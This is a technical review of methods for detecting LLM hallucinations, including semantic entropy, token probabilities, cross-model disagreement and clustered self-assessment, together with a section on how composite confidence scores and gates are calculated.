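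The main problem was that hallucinated answers often formed a single cluster, which happened for 39% of the hallucinated queries on the ambiguous questions, 99% on the financial summaries, and somewhere in between on the other datasets. Pawar and colleagues do not attribute that range to GPT-5.4 in particular. A wrong answer whose samples form a single cluster gets the most confident score possible, so a right answer can at best tie with it. If a share w of the wrong answers form single clusters, the AUROC of semantic entropy can't exceed 1 − w/2. At 99%, that limit is 0.505, even if every right answer also forms a single cluster.

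A single cluster may contain different wrong answers. The similarity thresholds of 0.80 to 0.95 may well have merged answers that differed in a date, a digit or a company name. In one finance example, the hallucinated answer differed from the expected one, 15 December 2022, only in giving the year as 2021. The results for von Neumann entropy, which used the same embeddings as semantic entropy but no threshold, support this explanation. On GPT-5.4 it scored 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on the cheques, where semantic entropy was no better than guessing. On GPT-4.1-mini, however, it scored only 0.468 and 0.581 on those datasets, so dropping the threshold is not a reliable remedy.

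### What token probabilities add

The token score in the table, which Pawar and colleagues call TopK, is the sum of two parts. The first measures how widely the model spread its probability over the leading candidates for each token, averaged over the ten answers. The second is the variance between answers in their average log-probability. Either part can indicate uncertainty even when all the answers have the same meaning. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, so the first part was always zero and the model's score was only the variance.

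Among queries whose answers all fell into one cluster, the median token score was higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of the seven datasets. The score still missed many errors, since 21% to 56% of the hallucinated queries, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for sound answers. An uninformative score would put about half of them there.

The two trained combinations, Gated and Stacked, use both kinds of evidence. Gated uses an entropy score when there are several clusters and a classifier based on token probabilities when there is only one. For every query, Stacked feeds the entropy scores, the number of clusters and the token features into a single classifier. The last column of the table shows one of the three versions of Stacked.

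Stacked led or shared the lead in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset that could be scored, and was within 0.05 AUROC of the leader in 20. Scores based only on the meaning of the answers led in one combination. These counts slightly favour Stacked because they use the best of its three versions in each combination.

Training such a classifier requires answers from the intended task that someone has marked as sound or hallucinated. The classifier can also learn features that have little to do with truth. On the reading-comprehension set, for instance, the strongest feature was response length, perhaps only because the right answers there are short. No method was clearly best on any dataset, since the top method's confidence interval always overlapped with at least one other method's.

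### Why a near-perfect fit to averages can mislead

An informal test by an engineering manager produced a much more favourable result. He asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast for the total playing time in one season of each of eight sports leagues. Each model answered every question five times with web search on and memory off, and he ran the test twice, which gave 320 answers. He also collected 320 answers to simpler questions about the winning scores in final games, with web search off, to see whether the models already knew about the leagues.

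For each set of five answers, he calculated stability as one minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. He measured accuracy by how close the answers came to the true number, averaged over the five. Across 64 such sets, R² was 0.94, meaning that a straight line based on stability accounted for 94% of the variation in average accuracy. He then removed the sets where a model had declined to answer a simpler question about the same league. For the remaining 52, R² was 0.995. R² for the models' stated confidence was 0.02.

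The fit is so close partly because the same errors determine both average accuracy and stability. Suppose the true playing time is 1,000 hours, and a model gives that figure four times and 700 once. The average accuracy is 0.94 and the stability is 0.86. If the wrong answer is 900 instead, the figures are 0.98 and 0.95. Cases like these fall near a straight line whatever caused the error. But in both cases the most common answer is right and the agreement rate is 0.8, so the two cases provide no evidence about whether agreement distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

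If the model gives 1,300 hours all five times, stability is a perfect 1.0 but accuracy is only 0.7. Similarly, ChatGPT-5-mini consistently overestimated the number of games for a Finnish women's basketball league. The filter was meant to remove such cases by checking whether a model knows anything about a topic before trusting its consistency, which is a reasonable idea. But it was tried on only one type of question, and the test half of the data used the same eight leagues as the development half.

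Averaging can hide a lot of error even when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a developer grades 100 answers at each of three agreement rates.

| Agreement rate | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 25 |

The three averages lie exactly on a straight line, so R² is 1. For the 300 individual answers, R² is only 0.03 and the AUROC is 0.60. The line correctly predicts that about 75 of the next 100 answers with an agreement rate of 0.9 will be right, but it can't identify which ones. The averages are enough to estimate how many errors to expect in a large batch. A developer deciding about one answer still faces a one-in-four chance of error at the highest agreement rate.

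### Where agreement is useful

Low agreement is a useful warning. In all four of Ding's setups in the table, majority answers with less than 80% agreement on GPQA were right only 30% to 38% of the time. Sending those answers to a person would catch about 61% of the wrong answers from mini with step-by-step reasoning. For gpt-4.1, it would catch only about 29%, because most of its wrong answers had at least 80% agreement.

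Agreement can also help decide when to stop sampling. Ding simulated stopping once the samples reached a consensus, which took an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged. Bahuguna drew eight samples and continued to 64 only if fewer than 75% of them agreed. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of a full vote while using 63% to 71% as many samples. These rules work because they only need to predict which answer would win the full vote, and agreement estimates that.

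High agreement is safer to act on when the model is already accurate on the task. Bahuguna cites a test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of the wrong answers, 60% (about 6% of all answers) had a consistency score of at least 0.8 when the input was varied without changing its meaning. If 80% to 100% of the right answers also scored at least 0.8, then 6% to 8% of the high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with about 10% of all answers. Most of the high-consistency answers would be right, but mainly because the models were already accurate.

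These figures may not hold for newer models. Ding's main results are for the gpt-4.1 family, the newest model in the BNY study was GPT-5.4, and Bahuguna's own tests used open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Even within one family, agreement did not become steadily more useful as model size increased, so a developer can't infer how useful it will be for a new model from results for an older or smaller one.

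## Why models repeat wrong answers, and what can reveal it

When a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, agreement cannot reveal the error. Detecting it requires information from outside the samples, and the kind of information that helps depends partly on why the model repeats the error.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's temperature-zero answer to a question and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. Some errors classed as self-consistent would vary with more sampling, since a wrong answer that the model gives 90% of the time would still appear in all 15 samples 21% of the time.

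One study tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well four kinds of method detect each type. They built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent errors and another whose wrong answers were all inconsistent errors, with the same number of right and wrong answers in both. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The table gives the range over four models and both datasets.

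| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer true or false | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because its AUROC can't exceed 0.5 when every wrong answer forms a single cluster. Two of the eight figures are slightly above that limit, probably because the entropy came from a separate set of samples. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those methods to fail. The trained classifier held up best, but it was trained on graded answers to the same dataset. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.69 to 0.79.

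These results suggest that agreement can become less useful as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors on a set of questions, and a larger model makes 50 of each. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC would be 0.82 on the small model and 0.67 on the larger one, even though the larger model makes fewer errors.

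### Misconceptions and position habits

Tan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two possible reasons models repeat wrong answers: common misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training. As an example of the first, many people believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, and training on text that repeats this mistake makes a model more likely to answer "Sydney".

If misconceptions were the main cause, different models should often repeat the same errors. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to Ding's finding that models from different companies often chose the same wrong option, because he counted only questions that both models got wrong. If Llama answered 80% of these questions correctly, the 9.6% would be about half of the questions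 that both models missed. The low overlap therefore doesn't rule out shared misconceptions.

Position habits account for some repeated errors in multiple-choice tests, but they can't explain those on open questions such as the ones in TriviaQA.

### Post-training

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to favour the kinds of answer people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two stages in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 22,267 factual questions. The models took the most probable token at every step, and confidence was measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A confident error was a wrong answer given with confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

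| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Post-training made confident errors 10 to 35 times as common. Confident right answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose less, from 3–4% to 11–26%. A rule that accepts answers based on token confidence would still let through several times as many errors per accepted answer as before.

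Part of the increase came from how the researchers asked the questions. The base models saw worked examples in the prompt, while the post-trained models received the question in their usual chat format, so Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models. Confident errors were then 4.1 to 13.7 times as common as in the base models, compared with 10.0 to 35.4 times in the chat format. By the researchers' own counts, dropping the chat format removed 49% to 85% of the added errors, depending on the model, yet they conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase. The count for post-trained Qwen3-8B is also 1,768 in one comparison and 924 in the other, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

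To see whether the models would repeat these errors, Huang and colleagues drew ten samples for each at temperature 0.7. In 68.4% of cases, all ten gave the same false answer. The sampling settings made this more likely, because with top-p at 0.9, the software can pick only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.9. Many tokens in these answers must have met that threshold.

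They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. Only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' errors were confident. If the 0.51 covers all questions, it is therefore hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.82 or more that Tan and colleagues found for inconsistent errors in models of similar size.

The explanation Huang and colleagues offer concerns preference training. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the training data consist of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let Δr be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The quantity that training minimises, and its slope, are

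loss = −ln σ(βΔr)

slope = −βσ(−βΔr)

Here β is a positive constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The slope is negative for every value of Δr, so training always favours a wider gap, even when the model has no knowledge that supports either answer. The slope gets closer to zero as the gap widens, since σ(−βΔr) is 0.5 when βΔr is 0, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4.

Huang and colleagues tested this by capping the gap, with a tighter cap where the model had been unsure before training. After one pass through the preference data, the cap reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, it reduced them by 35.3%, from 2,409 to 1,559. The cap mainly prevented the additional errors caused by longer training. Even with it, the model made far more confident errors than its base version.

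Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, those with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. Few people hold any belief about such subjects, so popular misconceptions are unlikely to explain most of these errors. More plausibly, the model lacks the fact and post-training turns a weak guess into a fixed answer.

### Reasoning

Althoubi tested whether working through a problem before answering makes errors more alike. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so any difference between the two modes comes from the reasoning, not the training data or model size. He compared the modes at 8 and 32 billion parameters and added four other models as a broader check. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples, half of them from the Qwen3 comparison.

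His measure, the collision index, is the chance that two different wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. The ten answers about Australia's capital include eight wrong ones, seven for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The index is (7 × 6 + 1 × 0) / (8 × 7) = 0.75. If the eight had split evenly between the two cities, it would have been 24/56, or 0.43. The two correct answers don't enter the calculation, so the index measures how alike the errors are rather than how many there are.

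The table shows the index averaged over problems with at least two wrong samples. It also shows the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

| Test and model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, off | Mostly wrong, on | Mostly wrong, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.51 | 0.38 | 3% | 11% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 3% | 12% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.26 | 0.14 | 17% | 80% |
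| AIME, 32B | 0.19 | 0.10 | 14% | 79% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 6% | 30% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 5% | 31% |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 34% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 27% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15% | 21% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 11% | 19% |

Errors were more alike with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. That would happen about once in 1,000 times if the comparisons were independent and each was equally likely to go either way. But they are not independent, because they share five problem sets and two models from one family. Individually, only six of the ten differences were clearly above zero.

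The two modes may also have made errors on different problems, since models solve the easier ones with reasoning on. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong samples. The index was higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

He argues that position habits can't explain the multiple-choice results because the weights and prompt were the same in both modes. Reasoning might change a position habit, though, and shuffling the options would be a more direct test. The three maths tests (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) have no options, so position can't explain their results.

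Reasoning also makes the models more accurate. On average, it cut the share of mostly wrong problems from 37% to 14%. The remaining errors are more likely to match, however, and agreement ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8B model, turning reasoning on lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four tests combined. The 32B model showed the same pattern. Even so, more errors need not get through, because there are fewer to begin with.

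Reasoning can also change what token probabilities indicate. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six signals. In the 8B model, a higher probability for the answer's own tokens raised the formula's estimate that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. He suggests that the model settles on an answer while reasoning, so the final tokens mainly indicate how firmly it has settled. The reversal did not occur in the 32B model, but developers who rely on token signals like those in the BNY study should test them again after changing the reasoning mode.

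### False claims that lead to more false claims

In a long answer, one mistake can make the next one look more certain. If a biography names the wrong university, later claims about teachers and classmates may consistently fit that university. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers against the web. After a false claim, the next claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false as it was after a true one, and the effect grew with model size.

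In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. In the 8B model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also 10,900 later claims, compared with 2,858 first ones. These figures suggest that a threshold set to catch the first mistake would miss many of those that follow. Asking about each claim in a new conversation should help, because it removes the earlier mistake from the input. The figures cover only false claims, so they do not show how well entropy separates false claims from true ones.

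### The argument that agreement is only clustering

*Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies its criticism of unsupervised clustering to the most common uncertainty scores and concludes that these scores can't detect confident errors. Its slides show a model naming Sydney as Australia's capital three times and a user trusting the answer because the model is confident.

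The label fits semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score, which both depend on how the samples group. *Position* also applies it to asking a model whether its own answer is true, although that involves only one answer. The paper claims that the model's internal states fall into regions of high and low belief. Its evidence is a plot of Qwen2.5-32B's internal states, in which the answers that the model rated likely to be true sit apart from the rest. This is the weakest part of the argument. The model computes the probability of "true" from those same states, so some separation would appear whatever the score measured.

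The paper also reports that the methods differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. Three methods each ranked questions from QASC, a set of science questions, by uncertainty. The paper compares the resulting lists of most uncertain questions using Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either. The last row gives the value expected for two random lists.

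| Pair of methods | Top 10% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue score | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy and the model's own judgement | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Eigenvalue score and the model's own judgement | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Two random lists | 0.05 | 0.18 |

A similarity of 0.13 means that the two lists share about 24% of their questions. So a developer who sends the most uncertain tenth of questions to a person would send mostly different questions depending on the method. The test covered one model and one dataset, and ties may have lowered the overlap, because with few samples, many questions have the same entropy. The low overlap is also some evidence against the claim that these methods all do the same thing, although different clustering algorithms can disagree about the same data.

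*Position* argues that an uncertainty score is useful for safety only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. It considers the objection that a score should measure what the model believes, whether or not it is true. On this view, if training has taught a model that Australia's capital is Sydney, a good score should report high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. The paper accepts the distinction between belief and truth, but notes that researchers already judge these scores by AUROC, which depends on which answers are correct.

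The reply is right about what agreement measures, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release an answer. A score computed without using the correct answers can still be related to correctness, as Ding's correlations show, and developers can measure that relationship by grading a batch of answers. But this would give every unanimous answer the same confidence, including "Sydney".

Althoubi calculates a related limit for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. A score based on the model's own output might rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so

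highest possible AUROC = K/a + (1 − K)c / (2a)

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of four-option GPQA questions right. By this calculation, it answered only 18% correctly without guessing, and the highest possible AUROC was 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605. Information from outside the model isn't subject to the 0.735 limit.

### Disagreement with other models

If a model repeats an error that other models don't share, comparing their answers can reveal it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use a similarity score between pairs of answers, which is 1 for identical meanings, and compute three quantities:

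AU = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

TU = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of the other models

EU = TU − AU

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) here means the variation within one model's answers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is doubt about whether this is the right model to use, and total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney", so its AU is 0. Of four other models, two always answer "Canberra", one "Melbourne" and one "Sydney". If different cities have a similarity of 0 and identical answers a similarity of 1, the first model's average similarity to the other four is 0.25, and its TU and EU are both 0.75. If all five models always answered "Canberra", AU, EU and TU would all be 0.

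Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks that included question answering, summarization, translation and maths. They compared two answers from each model with ten answers from one model, so both methods used ten samples. TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, which needs facts from several documents, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing.

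The gains look smaller when measured by the accuracy of the answers a system would release. When the most uncertain 20% of HotpotQA answers were withheld, 66.2% of the rest were right using AU and 69.2% using TU. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, switching from AU to TU lowered the figure from 75.0% to 73.0%. Other models are likely to share some of those misconceptions.

Cross-model disagreement helped most when the original model was consistent. Among the 5% of answers that varied least when the original model was asked repeatedly, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. An earlier proposal consults a second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately, so it would miss these errors. A developer with a limited budget may do better to use the second model to check unanimous answers.

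TU also depends on which other models are used. Models with similar training data may repeat the same error, leaving TU low, while much weaker models may disagree with a correct answer. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than more complex schemes, but Ding's results show that this does not guarantee independent errors.

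The method also gives false alarms on questions with many good answers, because two good summaries of the same text can differ widely. Across the tasks, EU detected errors better when the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). On such tasks, the models agree on the right answer and give different answers when they are wrong. When each model is right about different questions, the others often disagree with a correct answer.

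Tan and colleagues use a second model differently. They give it the question and the first model's answer, and train a classifier on its internal activity to predict whether the answer is right. They then combine its score with that of a similar classifier for the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

The method needs a set of graded answers to choose λ, the weight given to the second model. It raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The benefit may come as much from the second model's greater knowledge as from its independence. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, which means ignoring the first model altogether. The method also needs access to the inside of both models, so it won't work with most commercial services.

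### Letting the model choose among its own answers

A model may recognise a right answer that it rarely gives. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, use this possibility in four steps:

1. Take the model's temperature-zero answer and draw eight more samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning with an entailment classifier.
3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option for each cluster and a final option, "None of the above".
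4. Give this question to the same model and read off the probability of each option's letter.

The confidence in the original answer is the probability the model assigns to that answer's letter. In the Australian example, the options would be Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and none of these. If the model gave Sydney a probability of 0.3 with the alternatives listed, the confidence would be 0.3 instead of the agreement rate of 0.7. The clustering prevents "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" from appearing as separate options and splitting the probability.

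Cao and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their method's AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 on TriviaQA and from 0.82 to 0.85 on Natural Questions, higher than for every other method they compared. Its confidence was also better calibrated than the model's judgement of a single answer as true or false, with Brier scores on TriviaQA of 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.12 to 0.21. Two extra samples were enough for competitive results, so the method can take less compute than measuring agreement across many samples.

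Clustered self-assessment has much less information to use when every sample gives the same wrong answer, because the only alternative is then "None of the above". Leaving out the sampling step creates a similar situation, since the model then judges a single answer. Without that step, AUROC fell to between 0.74 and 0.89 on TriviaQA and between 0.61 and 0.80 on Natural Questions. Tan and colleagues found that this kind of judgement scored only 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors alone. The high averages for clustered self-assessment cover all errors, and probably depend mainly on questions where the samples varied.

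When a model gives the same answer every time, adding candidate answers from another model or a list of plausible alternatives would give it different answers to choose from. A developer would need to test whether the extra options also draw the model away from right answers.

Two features of the test may limit how far the results generalize. The Qwen3 and Gemma models had no instruction tuning. Most deployed assistants have had it, and Huang and colleagues found that post-training made token probabilities a worse guide to correctness. The original answer starts the first cluster, so it normally becomes option A, and a model biased towards the first option would assign it too much confidence. Shuffling the options and averaging the results would reduce that problem. The method also requires the probabilities of the option letters, which some commercial services do not provide.

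### Checking sources and running code

A reliable reference work can show that Australia's capital is Canberra, no matter how many models answer Sydney. *Position* recommends using external checks like this when evaluating uncertainty scores. Evaluators would first test a score on tasks with a definite result, such as programs they can run or maths problems with known answers. For open-ended text, they would split each answer into single claims and check them using search engines, databases or a proof checker such as Lean. The paper proposes these checks but doesn't test them.

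A source check can fail if the source is out of date, repeats the misconception or describes a different person with the same name. Good sources are also scarcer for obscure subjects, where Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common. Systems often use a language model to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and that model can misread the passage. Predictions and matters of taste may have no source that settles them.

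Running a program shows what it does, but someone has to know what it should do. A model that misreads the instructions may repeat the mistake in the tests it writes. Likewise, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question.

These checks require more resources than drawing samples, but running them only on answers where the samples disagree would miss every unanimous error. Developers can instead check all answers that could do serious harm, along with a random selection of unanimous ones. The selection has to be fairly large to be reassuring. If a developer checks 100 randomly selected unanimous answers and finds no errors, the true error rate among all unanimous answers could still be as high as about 3%.

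## How composite confidence scores are calculated

A composite score combines several ratings into one number. For a single answer, the ratings might cover how often the samples agree, whether a source supports the answer, and how clearly the model wrote it. A composite can also rate a whole model or application, using much the same arithmetic.

### From ratings to one number

The calculation usually has six steps:

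1. Choose the factors, for example evidence, clarity and structure.
2. Rate the answer on each factor. The rater can be a person, a language model or a formula.
3. Put the ratings on one scale, usually 0 to 1, with higher always better.
4. Give each factor a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Combine the ratings into a score.
6. Compare the score with bands, such as "high" from 0.70 upwards, that decide what happens to the answer.

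Most composites use a weighted average in step 5. If xᵢ is the rating on factor i and wᵢ is its weight,

score = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

In an invented example, evidence has a weight of 0.4, and clarity and structure have weights of 0.3 each. A polished answer with little support scores 0.30 for evidence and 0.95 each for clarity and structure. A rough but well-supported answer scores 0.90 for evidence and 0.50 each for clarity and structure.

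polished answer: 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.69

rough answer: 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.66

The polished answer comes out ahead even though evidence has the largest weight.

The ratings can also be pass or fail. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, has a language model mark each criterion 1 if the report meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The report's score is the total weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

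### Strong factors can hide a weak one

In a weighted average, a good rating on one factor can make up for a bad one on another, which is called compensation. The polished answer loses 0.24 to the rough one on evidence but gains 0.27 on clarity and structure. An answer with no evidence at all can still score 0.60.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that with any positive weights, a system can fail completely on a critical factor, do perfectly on the rest and still beat a system that is mediocre on everything. With the weights above, ratings of 0, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.60, while ratings of 0.59 on all three factors give 0.59.

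His paper deals with software that reads invoices, bank statements and similar documents. He measures errors by a weighted loss:

loss = Σ wₖeₖ / Σ wₖ

Here eₖ is 1 if the software got field k wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose an invoice has a payable total with a weight of 5 and 19 descriptive fields with a weight of 1 each. If only the total is wrong, the loss is 5/24, or 0.21. With 95 descriptive fields instead, the same error gives a loss of 0.05, but the customer still pays the wrong amount.

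A weighted geometric mean limits compensation by multiplying the ratings instead of adding them:

score = Πᵢ xᵢ^wᵢ

One stricter rule uses the lowest rating as the score. Another adds a minimum rating for a chosen factor and rejects any answer below it. The choice of rule changes which of the two example answers does better.

| Rule | Polished, poorly supported | Rough, well supported |
|---|---|---|
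| Weighted average | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Lowest rating | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average, with evidence of at least 0.5 required | rejected | 0.66 |

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates its score as the geometric mean of four components, including reasoning validity and answer agreement. In its comparison of rules for combining the components, an ordinary average stayed near 0.68 when one component fell to zero, while the geometric mean approached zero. The paper treats high agreement combined with invalid or unsupported reasoning as a possible silent failure. This could expose some errors that the model repeats across answers, provided the reasoning ratings don't contain the same mistake.

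The geometric mean is very sensitive to small changes in low ratings. If the polished answer's evidence rating fell from 0.05 to 0.01, its score would drop from 0.29 to 0.15, though few raters could reliably tell those two levels apart. Using the lowest rating as the score is even riskier, because one mistaken rating decides the result. *AdaRubric* (2026) offers all three rules for combining the scores of an AI agent's successive steps. It uses a weighted average by default and recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step disqualifies the agent's work.

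### Gates

A gate handles a requirement that nothing else can make up for. Lonkar accepts a system only if it meets two conditions:

overall score ≥ τ, and Uₘ ≤ ηₘ for every gate m

Each gate covers one kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount, a missing minus sign or the wrong currency. The gate uses Uₘ, an upper confidence limit on the error rate, instead of the observed rate, so a system doesn't pass automatically by making no errors in a small test. The paper argues that a composite may rank the systems that pass but should not decide which ones pass. It leaves the choice of τ and the limits ηₘ to whoever is responsible for the work, who must set them before seeing the results. The paper is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence about how many systems such gates would reject.

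*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) combines seven factors, each rated from 0 to 5, into a weighted average: factual accuracy, traceable evidence, consistent numbers, completeness, source discipline (adding nothing that the sources don't support), usefulness for a decision, and ease of review. For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja recommends a total of at least 4.0 and no factor below 3, with any 0 or 1 disqualifying. The rule against 0s and 1s matters when the figures are averages over several documents, because an average above 3 can hide a single 1. For a single output it is redundant, since the minimum of 3 already excludes those ratings.

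Ahuja tested the score on four models and five banking tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main rater. Sixteen of the 20 combinations averaged at least 4.0, but the minimum of 3 on each criterion would reject two of them. Both were for writing company profiles from annual reports and other filings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.00 overall and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.05, but each averaged only 2.67 for usefulness. On Ahuja's scale, a 2 for usefulness means a reviewer would have to make significant additions. GPT-5.5 passed with 4.48 overall and no average below 4.

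Gates can also respond to specific failures. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) adds up ratings from 1 to 3 for instruction-following, justification and evidence. If the judging model finds a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction, that finding overrides the total.

Applying gates in ordinary code is safer than describing them in the judging model's prompt. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) points out that a model that applies these rules itself may skip a check or enforce a score limit inconsistently. In the paper's design, the model rates the criteria, and a fixed program applies the gates and computes the result.

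If a gate sets a minimum evidence rating of 0.5, an answer rated 0.49 fails and one rated 0.50 passes despite the tiny difference, so ratings close to the minimum are worth checking again.

### Where the weights come from

In the two-answer example, which answer scores higher depends on the weight given to evidence. If clarity and structure share the remaining weight equally, the answers tie when evidence has a weight of about 0.43. At 0.40 the polished answer scores higher, but at 0.50 it scores 0.63 and the other answer scores 0.70. Without data, it would be hard to defend choosing 0.40 over 0.50.

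Ahuja suggests different weights for different kinds of work. Consistent numbers get 0.25 when a model extracts terms from a contract but 0.05 when it drafts a memo. He describes these defaults as informed by practice rather than derived from data. He used equal weights for his main results. Applying his weights for company profiles would lower Opus's score from 4.00 to about 3.98, so it would miss the required total as well as the minimum for usefulness.

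He also lists ways to derive the weights. Experts can compare the factors two at a time, which takes 21 comparisons for seven factors and produces weights that reflect their opinions. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, gives more weight to factors that account for more of the variation in the ratings, whether or not those factors matter. The most rigorous method he lists is to record which outputs reviewers accepted and fit the weights to those decisions. The resulting score predicts whether reviewers will accept an answer, but they can accept a wrong one.

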